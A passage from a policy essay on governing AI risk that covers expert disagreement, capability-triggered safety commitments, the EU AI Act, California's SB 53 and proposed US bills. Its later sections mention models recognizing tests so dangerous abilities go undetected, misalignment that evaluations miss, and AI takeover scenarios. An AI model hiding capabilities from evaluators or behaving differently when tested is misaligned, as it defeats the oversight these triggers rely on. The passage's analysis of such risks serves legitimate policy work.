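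Lohn shows that a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could have the same Belief in it, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has asked each expert the two extra questions that would be enough to find out.

Lohn warns that when experts conflict, it can be wrong to treat Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities and compare them with the break-even point. The values also depend on the rule for combining the experts' answers. If one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to none, and another assigns 20% and 80%, one rule gives a Plausibility of about 4% and another gives 32%. Plausibility is high for anything that people know little about. By that measure an alien landing might look quite plausible, which is roughly the kind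 of reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. Plausibility is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for evidence than for justifying an expensive restriction.

### Rules that wait for a stated capability

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when tests show that a model can do a specified thing. For example, a company might promise extra security and monitoring for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. LeCun and Bengio could both accept a trigger for AI that escapes human control, LeCun because he expects it never to apply and Bengio because he fears that it will.

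Companies adopted such triggers first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the frameworks are built on these "if-then" commitments. In the versions it describes, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until the safeguards were good enough, and Meta would not release a model it rated high risk. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies keep such promises.

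Lawmakers in the EU and California have adopted weaker versions, in which no named capability automatically stops a release. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish how they will respond.

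Congress is considering three proposals for stronger rules, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. They would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Under MONITOR, every advanced model would need approval before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a notable change for one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

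### When a trigger comes too late

A trigger works only if someone notices the capability in time. Models can recognize tests, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo's group agreed in Asterisk that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. A trigger tied to release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

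Officials also need time to respond. Suppose they want safeguards in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and they need d months to act. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, the trigger has to be set at

40 / 2^(d/T) hours.

With six months to act and a doubling time of four months, that is about 14 hours. Google DeepMind's framework has early-warning tests for this reason. An early trigger leaves time to react, but it will sometimes impose burdens for a danger that never appears.

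The calculation assumes that progress stays on trend. If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the trigger would have to be set at less than 40 minutes, a level that AI has already passed. A trigger would help least in this situation, which is the one Paul Christiano fears most. A ban on superintelligence, such as the one described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), has a similar difficulty because, if the pessimists are right, it would have to stop developers before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

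FAS suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive while there is still time to act. Evidence about AI hacking may well arrive in time, because testers can measure it and victims can report attacks. Kokotajlo might not expect timely evidence about an AI takeover, since he thinks alignment tests will become less useful. That would explain why he wants companies to slow their AI research now.
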